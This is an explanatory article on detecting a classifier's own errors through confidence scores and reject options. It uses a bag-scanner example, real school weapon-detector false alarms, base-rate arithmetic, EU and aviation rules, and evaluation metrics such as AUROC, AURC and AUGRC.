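# Detecting a classifier's own errors in high-security settings: misclassification detection and confidence estimation

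## Classifiers, confidence scores and the option to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. It might sort emails into spam and not spam, or X-ray images of bags into "clear", "knife" and "gun". Every classifier of practical interest makes mistakes. Misclassification detection, which some researchers call failure prediction, is the task of telling a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones at the time of use, before the correct answers are known. The usual approach is to give each prediction a confidence score, a number used to rank predictions from most to least trustworthy, and to pass the lowest-scoring inputs to a person or another system.

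The option to reject dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed numerals on cheques. The basic mathematics has changed little since, but the confidence score now usually comes from a neural network.

### From logits to probabilities

A neural network passes an input through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs fit a large set of examples that people have already labelled. In a classifier with n classes, the last layer produces n raw scores, the logits, written z₁ to zₙ. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

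pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here pₖ is the probability for class k, and exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the bag scanner produces logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 for one image:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.80 |
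| knife | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.18 |
| gun | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.02 |

The three exponentials sum to 68.43, so the probability of "clear" is 54.60 divided by 68.43, or 0.80. The scanner labels the bag clear because that class has the highest probability. The predicted class's probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and is the standard confidence score.

Small changes in the logits can change the MSP substantially. If the logit for "clear" rises from 4 to 6, its probability rises from 0.80 to 0.97. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the high confidences that softmax often produces to the fast-growing exponential function it uses. Doubling all three original logits also raises the probability of "clear", from 0.80 to 0.95, without changing the predicted class or the order of the other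 two. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions, with identical accuracy, but assign them very different probabilities.

### Accepting and rejecting

To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold t. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, describe the result as a pair of functions, a classifier h and a confidence score g. For an input x, the rule is:

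output h(x) if g(x) ≥ t; otherwise reject x

When the system accepts a prediction, it acts on it. Otherwise it rejects the prediction, withholding it and sending the input wherever it would have gone without the classifier, such as to a human specialist. With a threshold of 0.75, the scanner accepts its prediction for the bag in the table and lets the bag through. If a knife lies under the laptop, this is a silent error, meaning a wrong prediction with high enough confidence for the system to accept it. With a threshold of 0.90, the same bag goes to an officer, who finds the knife. If the bag was clear, the officer has spent a few minutes on an unnecessary check.

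Raising the confidence threshold can only reduce the number of errors the system accepts, but it also sends more correct predictions to review. The right threshold depends on how much harm an accepted error does and how much work a review takes.

### Chow's rule

In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best threshold for rejecting an input. His machines read numerals in magnetic ink, and he considered "undetected errors" the most serious problem in designing them. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the paper and its 1970 sequel.

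The argument takes a few lines. Let a correct accepted prediction cost nothing, let an error cost 1, and let a review cost d, a fraction of an error. Let p be the true probability, given this particular input, that the top class is right. Accepting the prediction then costs 1 − p on average, and rejecting it costs d. Accepting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when 1 − p ≤ d, so the rule is:

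accept only if p ≥ 1 − d

If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, d is 0.01 and the cut-off is 0.99. The bag in the table is far below that. Accepting it carries a 20% chance of an error, so the expected loss is equivalent to 20 reviews, when one review would settle the matter. For a bag with a probability of 0.995, the expected loss is equivalent to half a review, so it should be accepted.

Chow's 1957 treatment is more general because it assigns each kind of mistake its own loss. Misreading a four as an asterisk, for example, may matter less than misreading it as a nine. The machine then picks the option, including rejection, with the lowest expected loss. For a bag scanner, if wrongly labelling a bag "clear" is as bad as 1,000 reviews and wrongly labelling it "gun" is as bad as five, then "clear" needs a probability of at least 0.999 and "gun" needs only 0.80.

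The 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* returns to equal costs and shows that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. Every accepted prediction has at most a probability d of being wrong, so at a cut-off of 0.99 (d = 0.01), no more than 1% of accepted predictions are wrong on average. As the cut-off rises, catching each additional error takes more rejections. Predictions right at the cut-off have a probability d of being wrong, so at 0.99 it takes about a hundred more rejections to catch one more error.

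The option to reject makes a good classifier safer but helps a poor one much less, because the share of inputs the rule rejects depends on how well the classes separate. Chow analysed the case of two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width. When the centres are four standard deviations apart, a classifier that must always decide is wrong on 2.3% of inputs. With a cut-off of 0.99, his formulas give silent errors on 0.08% of inputs and rejections on 20%. When the centres are only two standard deviations apart, the classifier that must always decide is wrong on 16% of inputs. The same cut-off reduces silent errors to 0.05% but rejects 90% of inputs, which leaves little reason to use the classifier.

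Chow also concluded that an operator can compute the error rate on accepted inputs without identifying any of the errors, because the average of 1 − p over those inputs is the share that are misclassified. This holds only if p is the true probability that the classification is correct.

### Why the premise fails

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that Chow's rule is not directly usable in practice because the true probability is unknown. A neural network provides only an estimate, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Cattelan and Silva point out that if the softmax outputs did equal the true probabilities, the MSP would be the best possible confidence score when all errors are equally serious. That makes it the natural baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as one in 2016, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution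 Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat.

The softmax outputs usually do not equal the true probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate but overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

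Guo and colleagues begin their explanation with the loss that training minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the bag in the table really is clear, the loss is 0.23, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.05 without changing the prediction. A large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and from then on training can keep lowering the loss simply by pushing probabilities towards 1. This makes the probabilities less reliable on new images. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause, but in their experiments the effect accompanied greater depth and width and weaker regularisation, the family of techniques that restrain a network from fitting its training data too closely.

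Suppose an error is as bad as 100 reviews, so Chow's rule sets the cut-off at an MSP of 0.99. If predictions with that score are right only 95% of the time, accepting one carries an expected loss equal to five reviews, rather than the one review the operator assumed.

Neural networks can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the model and the data, although they are commonly described as overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were only slightly overconfident on data like their training data, and became more so as the data moved away from it. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image classifiers and found that their confidence was too low on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.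 An older and less accurate model, the Vision Transformer, had a gap of 3.8 points. Underconfidence is the safer fault because it lets fewer errors through, although it sends too many inputs to review. However, a cut-off of 0.99 still does not correspond to the 99% probability of being correct that Chow's rule requires.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on labelled data held back from training. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, it cut ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points. But the constant suits only the conditions in which it was chosen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted it on clean satellite images and then added cloud. For one model, the gap was 40.0 points without the correction and 40.3 with it.

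*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single cut-off no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

However, a system can decide whether to accept a prediction without knowing the exact probability that it is correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a review is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the cut-off is 0.8. The system accepts the prediction whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A distorted score can therefore still lead to the right decisions, provided that it ranks the inputs correctly and somebody adjusts the threshold to match.

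### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers use confidence scores for several purposes, and a score that serves one of them well can serve another badly. The bag scanner, with its three classes, shows the differences:

- Misclassification detection aims to give wrong predictions lower scores than right ones, among inputs that do belong to the known classes. The bag with a knife under the laptop, which the scanner labels clear, should score lower than bags that really are clear.
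- Selective classification aims to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping errors among the accepted ones rare. Of 10,000 bags a day, the airport wants to know how many can pass without an officer's attention, and how many of those will carry the wrong label.
- Calibration aims to make stated probabilities agree with how often predictions are right. Of all the bags that the scanner labels with a probability of 0.80, 80% should have the correct label.
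- Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to pick out inputs that belong to none of the classes. A bag with a hand grenade in it is neither clear, nor a knife, nor a gun.

Misclassification detection and selective classification are so similar that Zhu and colleagues treat the names as synonyms. Both rank predictions by confidence, but selective classification also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. A scanner that mislabels one bag in five may do well at misclassification detection because its confidence scores separate mistakes from correct labels almost perfectly. It could still let more weapons through than a scanner that mislabels one bag in a thousand, even if that scanner's scores separate them poorly.

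A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking its correct predictions above its errors, and it can rank them well while being poorly calibrated. A scanner that is right on 90% of bags and gives every prediction a confidence of exactly 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding errors because they are all the same. A scanner that gives all its correct predictions 0.60 and all its wrong ones 0.55 is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.58 catches every error. Zhu and colleagues found that several popular methods for improving calibration made errors harder to detect.

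OOD detection differs from detecting mistakes among known classes. Those mistakes tend to occur near the border between two classes, where the top probability is low, but inputs from outside the known classes can lie anywhere. Suppose a classifier separates knives from guns by width alone. An object that is neither, but is twice as wide as any gun, lies further from the border than real guns do, so softmax gives "gun" a probability close to 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Zhu and colleagues show that the best rule for catching such inputs compares how likely the input is among ordinary data with how likely it is among foreign data, without using the top class probability. This comparison gives little help with misclassifications, such as a knife mistaken for an umbrella because they look alike.

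An input is not OOD in this sense just because it looks unfamiliar. If the airport buys a new X-ray machine whose images have different colours, a knife in those images still belongs to the same class as before. The scanner may well label it "clear", and misclassification detection is meant to catch that mistake.

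## Why security settings need errors to be caught

The bag scanner in the last section was hypothetical, but schools, police forces and companies use similar classifiers, and some of their errors are on public record. One of the best documented is a false alarm at a Maryland school in October 2025.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. When the software's estimate passes a set threshold, the company's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to alert the school (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilert?*). Baltimore County's school district introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by the following spring.

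On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating crisps and waiting for a lift home. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what followed. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and police drew their guns on Allen.

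Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, the office found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district told investigators that it had trained its principals before turning the system on, but it could not produce attendance records. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the office also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

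The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, and disputed the popular account that the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag. Under both explanations, the software reported a gun where there was none. The office also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather remains unconvinced. The office's reasoning doesn't settle the question, because a detector can make more errors on one group without ever receiving race as an input. Only a comparison of error rates between groups would show whether this one does.

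The four students sued on 17 November 2026. Their claims go further than the inspector general's findings, and no court has ruled on them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which represents the students, alleges in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. The committee's case summary, *Omnilert*, adds that the company's reviewers missed the error before the district's staff caught it. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the complaint says eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. The students want damages and a court order barring the district from using the system until it has adequate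 procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Omnilert maintains that its software worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for people to review.

If the 90% figure is right, a threshold on the confidence score would probably not have stopped this alert, because the wrong prediction had a high score. People caught the error quickly, but the principal overlooked the cancellation and, by Simpson's account of the complaint, the officers who responded had not seen it. A system that detects errors therefore also needs to withdraw predictions in a way that recipients cannot easily miss. The following month, police searched Parkville High, another school in the district, after an Omnilert alert recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*, and found no weapon.

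### Why most alerts are false

According to the inspector general's figures, which Matthews reports, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. So out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police. The students' lawyers cite the same investigation to claim that over 99% of alerts were false positives. This slightly overstates the error rate, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

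A high proportion of false alerts doesn't require a bad detector. It follows from looking for something rare. Suppose that one person in 100,000 entering a building carries a gun, that the detector flags 99% of the people who do, and that it flags only 0.1% of the people who don't. For ten million entries, the results are roughly:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 99 | 1 | 100 |
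| Unarmed | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,099 | 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,099 alerts, 99 are real, or about one in a hundred. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

P(armed | alert) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Better detection hardly changes this. A detector that caught every gun would still produce 10,000 false alerts and only 100 real ones. The false-alarm rate matters much more. If it fell tenfold, to 0.01%, about one alert in eleven would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, it would have to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the rate of guns.

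By the same arithmetic, 90% confidence that a person is armed requires very strong evidence. Before the camera sees anything, the odds that a given person is armed are about 1 to 100,000. To raise them to 9 to 1, the image must be some 900,000 times as likely to come from an armed person as from an unarmed one. An ordinary alert from the detector in the table multiplies the odds by only 990. Now suppose a network was trained on images half of which showed guns, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated for that collection. A score of 90% then means that an image from the collection is nine times as likely to show a gun as not. At the building's entrance, where guns are much rarer, the same image implies a chance of about one in 11,000. Whatever Omnilert's 90% measures, it can't be read as a 90% chance of a gun without knowing how common guns were in the data behind it.

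An alert may be worth checking even if it has only a 1% chance of being real. In the earlier bag scanner example, a missed weapon was as bad as 1,000 reviews. By that measure, ignoring such an alert is as bad, on average, as doing ten reviews, while checking it takes only one. But this assumes that checking means glancing at a picture. Sending eight armed officers takes far more resources and can itself get somebody killed.

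Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off an AI weapons detector in 2026 because of false alarms. The system, Wi-AI, used small sensors near the entrances to measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looked for disturbances typical of a weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". CurvePoint, the developer, said the school was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed conditions there for making the signals inconsistent. The school will get its money back and is keeping its walk-through detector.

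Even at 95%, the system would have been a poor primary screen. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless students stops 50 of every 1,000 each morning. Accuracy is also the wrong measure when threats are rare. If one student in 100,000 is armed, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate but misses every armed student.

Face identification has the same problem. Police compare passing faces with a watch list, and the software raises an alert when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. Almost no one who walks past is on the list. South Wales Police reported 2,470 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, of which 2,297 were wrong. By contrast, London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. A false-alarm rate that low overcomes the rarity of the targets, although the ten people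 wrongly flagged still face the consequences.

The argument is older in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 1999) considers a network that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about 30 alerts, two thirds of them real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,020 alerts, and an analyst would have to check roughly 50 false ones for every real one. A malware filter that checks every file entering a company faces similar numbers.

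### The weapon that raises no alarm

All these figures concern alerts, so they leave out the single armed person in the table whom the detector let through and any wanted people who walked past the London cameras without a match.

In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had Omnilert's software. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026. According to Matthews, the complaint alleges that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much its performance depended on camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. No court has established these allegations either.

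Reviewing alerts cannot catch such an error. When a detector misses a gun, it outputs "no weapon", often with high confidence, and nobody looks at the image. In the table, staff who check all 10,099 alerts perfectly will turn away 99 armed people and clear everyone else who was flagged, but they will miss the hundredth armed person, who is among the 9,989,901 people who caused no alert.

Only one of those 9,989,901 predictions is wrong. If a missed weapon is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the expected loss from accepting an average prediction is about a ten-thousandth of a review, so Chow's rule, applied to the group as a whole, would accept them all. A review is worthwhile only where the chance of a hidden weapon is at least one in 1,000, about ten thousand times the average. The operator has to find the few predictions that are that risky among ten million that all carry the same label.

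That requires a confidence score for the predictions of "no weapon" as well as for the alerts. Suppose that the staff can inspect another 10,000 people, about 0.1% of those who caused no alert. If they choose at random, they have one chance in a thousand of finding the missed gun. If they choose the people whose predictions have the lowest confidence scores, they will find the gun if its carrier is among them, but they will miss it if the carrier's score is as high as a typical unarmed visitor's. Much of the value of misclassification detection in security work therefore depends on whether missed weapons tend to get low confidence scores. A threshold applied only to alerts does not help to find these weapons.

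### Few known errors, determined opponents, little time

In medicine, too, some errors do more harm than others and targets are rare. A screening programme may test thousands of healthy people for each one with a disease. Security settings usually present three further difficulties.

Operators of security systems learn about very few of their classifiers' errors. A patient whose tumour a scan missed will usually fall ill, and the hospital can go back to the scan. But if someone carries a gun into a building and out again undetected, there is no sign that the detector failed. The labelled examples collected in daily use therefore come almost entirely from alerts and include few missed threats.

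If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of guns, they would have to test it on about 300 guns without a miss. If one person in 100,000 is armed, finding 300 guns in normal use would mean screening about 30 million people. Studying how confidence scores behave on missed guns is even harder because it requires many misses. At a 1% miss rate, collecting 100 of them would mean screening about a billion people.

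Testers can instead carry dummy weapons past the cameras, and any serious evaluation has to do something similar. The result depends on how well the testers imitate the people they are worried about. Holding up a pistol in good light, for example, does little to test whether the system can detect one half hidden by a coat.

Attackers look for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, whereas lighting and camera angles vary regardless of its weaknesses. Someone smuggling a weapon looks for whatever the detector misses, and a malware author can test a file against commercial filters and alter it until it passes. An error rate measured on ordinary data may therefore greatly understate the error rate on the inputs that matter most.

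Lastly, people or machines often act on a prediction before anyone has checked it. At Kenwood, the police arrived 19 minutes after the alert. Software can act in seconds. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee distributed an update that labelled svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. In offices and hospitals around the world, computers running a common version of Windows XP disabled the file automatically, before anyone could reject the label, and crashed or lost their network connections.

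### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed general law on systems like these. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles are relevant to catching errors.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, resist the tendency to rely too much on its output, override that output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, it also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration and border control, where much face identification takes place.

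The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the article includes measures against inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes.

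Neither article mentions misclassification detection, confidence scores or an option to reject. A provider could declare an accuracy of 99.9% and arrange for human oversight without disclosing whether the system is less confident on the 0.1% of inputs it misclassifies. The Act does tell the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which could eventually include measures of error detection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to connect the Act's legal terms with those of machine-learning research, partly to help with that work.

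These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

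Even then, the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to many security classifiers. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure, so an ordinary malware filter is unlikely to count as high-risk. A camera system that detects guns doesn't obviously match any use on the Act's high-risk list. The education entries, for example, cover admissions, assessment and cheating in tests.

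The clearest official statement of the idea is a voluntary principle called "knowledge limits", published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under this principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output, which is close to a definition of classification with a reject option.

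### What aviation requires

Aviation has required some systems to detect their own errors for decades. An aircraft landing by satellite navigation relies on a computed position that may be wrong. For the most common kind of precision approach, International Civil Aviation Organization standards allow at most a two in ten million chance per approach that the position is dangerously wrong and the pilots are not warned within six seconds. The standards call this property integrity and set it separately from accuracy. The equivalent for a classifier is a limit on errors that occur without a warning.

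Receivers can meet such limits because they have spare measurements. Four satellites are enough to fix a position. With a fifth, the receiver can check whether all five agree, and with a sixth it can usually work out which one is faulty and ignore it. Engineers have also studied the patterns in satellite signal errors for years. A classifier given a single image has no spare measurements, so any warning about its prediction has to come from the same image and usually from the same network.

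The broader rules for aircraft equipment are no easier for a classifier to satisfy. Paragraph 25.1309 of the European certification specifications for large aeroplanes requires that a failure capable of destroying the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single failure be able to destroy the aircraft. The crew must also receive information about unsafe operating conditions. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate, since the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. For conventional software, manufacturers rely instead on a documented process that traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A trained network has no particular lines of code for recognising a runway, so this process does not work for a classifier's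 output.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addressed the gap in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It asks developers to monitor how confident the system's outputs are and whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and to give users procedures for responding. This is closer to misclassification detection than anything in the two AI Act articles, but it is only guidance. Neither the navigation standards nor paragraph 25.1309 mentions misclassification detection, though a manufacturer might use it to help show that a design is safe.

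How much such a monitor would help depends on how independent it is of the classifier. If a classifier mislabels one image in 1,000 and a separate monitor misses one error in 1,000, the pair lets through one error per million images, provided that the two fail for unrelated reasons. A confidence score computed by the classifier itself doesn't ensure this independence, because the glare that makes a taxiway look like a runway can also produce a high confidence score. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully, therefore pairs the complex function with a simpler monitor and a trusted backup that takes control when the monitor detects a problem.

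## How error detection is measured

To measure how well a confidence score detects errors, a tester runs the classifier on inputs whose correct labels are known, sorts the predictions from most to least confident, and checks where the errors fall. A threshold can separate the errors from the correct predictions if all the errors are at the bottom, but any errors near the top will pass it. Researchers have several metrics for summarizing such a ranking as one number, and which of two confidence scores is rated better can depend on the metric.

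### One ranking and ten cut-offs

Suppose the bag scanner labels ten bags, and its fourth and tenth most confident predictions are wrong. The operator can accept only the top prediction, or the top two, and so on up to all ten. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted predictions

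Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, added a third quantity, generalised risk, which divides the same errors by all predictions, including the rejected ones:

generalised risk = accepted errors / all predictions

| Rank of last accepted prediction | That prediction is | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
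|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 50% | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 60% | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | right | 80% | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | right | 90% | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 0.200 | 0.2 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here it stays at zero for the first three cut-offs, rises to 0.25 when the first error is accepted, and then falls as more correct predictions are accepted, even though the error remains among them. Generalised risk never falls as coverage grows, because each accepted error adds 0.1 and each correct prediction adds nothing.

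Selective risk is useful for judging how far to trust an accepted prediction. At 40% coverage, one accepted bag in four has the wrong label. Generalised risk is more useful for counting the errors accepted over a whole day, since it includes every bag screened that day, and one in ten of those is accepted with the wrong label. Researchers often report selective risk at a few fixed coverages. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for image classifiers, uses 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

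### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = P(score of a correct prediction > score of a wrong one)

A tied pair counts as half. The example has eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, so there are 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error at rank 4 scores below three of the correct predictions, and the error at rank 10 scores below all eight. Therefore 11 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 11/16, or 0.69. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

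FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones. The name comes from treating correct predictions as "positives", which makes an accepted error a false positive. With eight correct predictions, accepting 95% of them means accepting all eight. The threshold then falls after rank 9, so the system accepts one of the two errors and FPR95 is 50%.

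FPR95 describes a single threshold, which the operator did not choose. For example, the building in the last section has ten million entries and staff who can inspect 10,000 extra people. A threshold that keeps 95% of the correct "no weapon" predictions would send them about 500,000 people.

### AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC

Instead of picking one cut-off, a tester can average over all of them. The most common average is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. If Rₖ is the selective risk when the system accepts the top k of n predictions, then:

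AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The AURC here is 0.120, the average of the ten selective risks in the table, and lower is better. No ranking of these predictions could reach zero, because the classifier makes two errors and the last cut-offs have to include them. The best possible ranking would put the errors at ranks 9 and 10, for an AURC of 0.031.

Excess AURC subtracts that best possible value:

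excess AURC = AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking

In the example, the excess AURC is 0.088, using the unrounded figures. Traub and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that this measure still depends on the classifier's accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to leave only the quality of the ranking. On a large test set, random scores give an excess AURC of about 0.18 for a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time and about 0.02 for one that is wrong 2% of the time. The second ranking therefore appears nine times better, although both are worthless.

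AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues propose as a replacement, averages the generalised risk:

AUGRC = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

where Gₖ is the generalised risk when the system accepts the top k predictions. The last column of the table averages 0.080, and the best possible ranking would give 0.030. AUGRC is therefore the share of all inputs that become silent errors, averaged over the cut-offs. Traub and colleagues also derive it from the accuracy, a, and AUROC:

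AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The formula gives 0.070 for the example because it joins the ten points with sloping lines, while the plain average uses steps. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, shows that the two versions differ by the error rate divided by 2n. The difference is 0.01 for ten bags and only 0.00001 for ten thousand, but Kuboyama warns that it can change a comparison.

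The formula also shows that two classifiers with the same AUROC can let through very different numbers of silent errors. If accuracy rises from 80% to 99% while AUROC stays at 11/16, AUGRC falls from 0.070 to 0.003, which means about a twentieth as many silent errors.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for any measure that averages over thresholds. It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed. The ranking part should have a plain meaning based on how many pairs are out of order. The measure should also work with any confidence score and with any way of measuring how serious an error is.

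By their account AURC fails the second and third requirements, AUROC fails the first, second and fifth, and AUGRC meets all five. They wrote the requirements and designed AUGRC themselves, so its full marks are no surprise. But the failure of AURC is real, and ten predictions are enough to show it:

| Errors at ranks | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC | AUGRC | Errors accepted at 50% coverage | Errors accepted at 90% coverage |
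|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 10 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.120 | 0.080 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 8 | 0.69 | 100% | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the errors from ranks 4 and 10 to ranks 6 and 7 leaves accuracy at 80%. AUROC gets worse because one more pair is in the wrong order, but AURC improves from 0.120 to 0.112.

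This happens because AURC gives heavy weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error at rank r adds (1/r + … + 1/n)/n to AURC, because it raises the selective risk at every cut-off from r onwards, and raises it most at cut-offs that include few predictions. The same error adds (n − r + 1)/n² to AUGRC. In the example, an error at rank 1 counts 29 times as much as one at rank 10 under AURC, and ten times as much under AUGRC.

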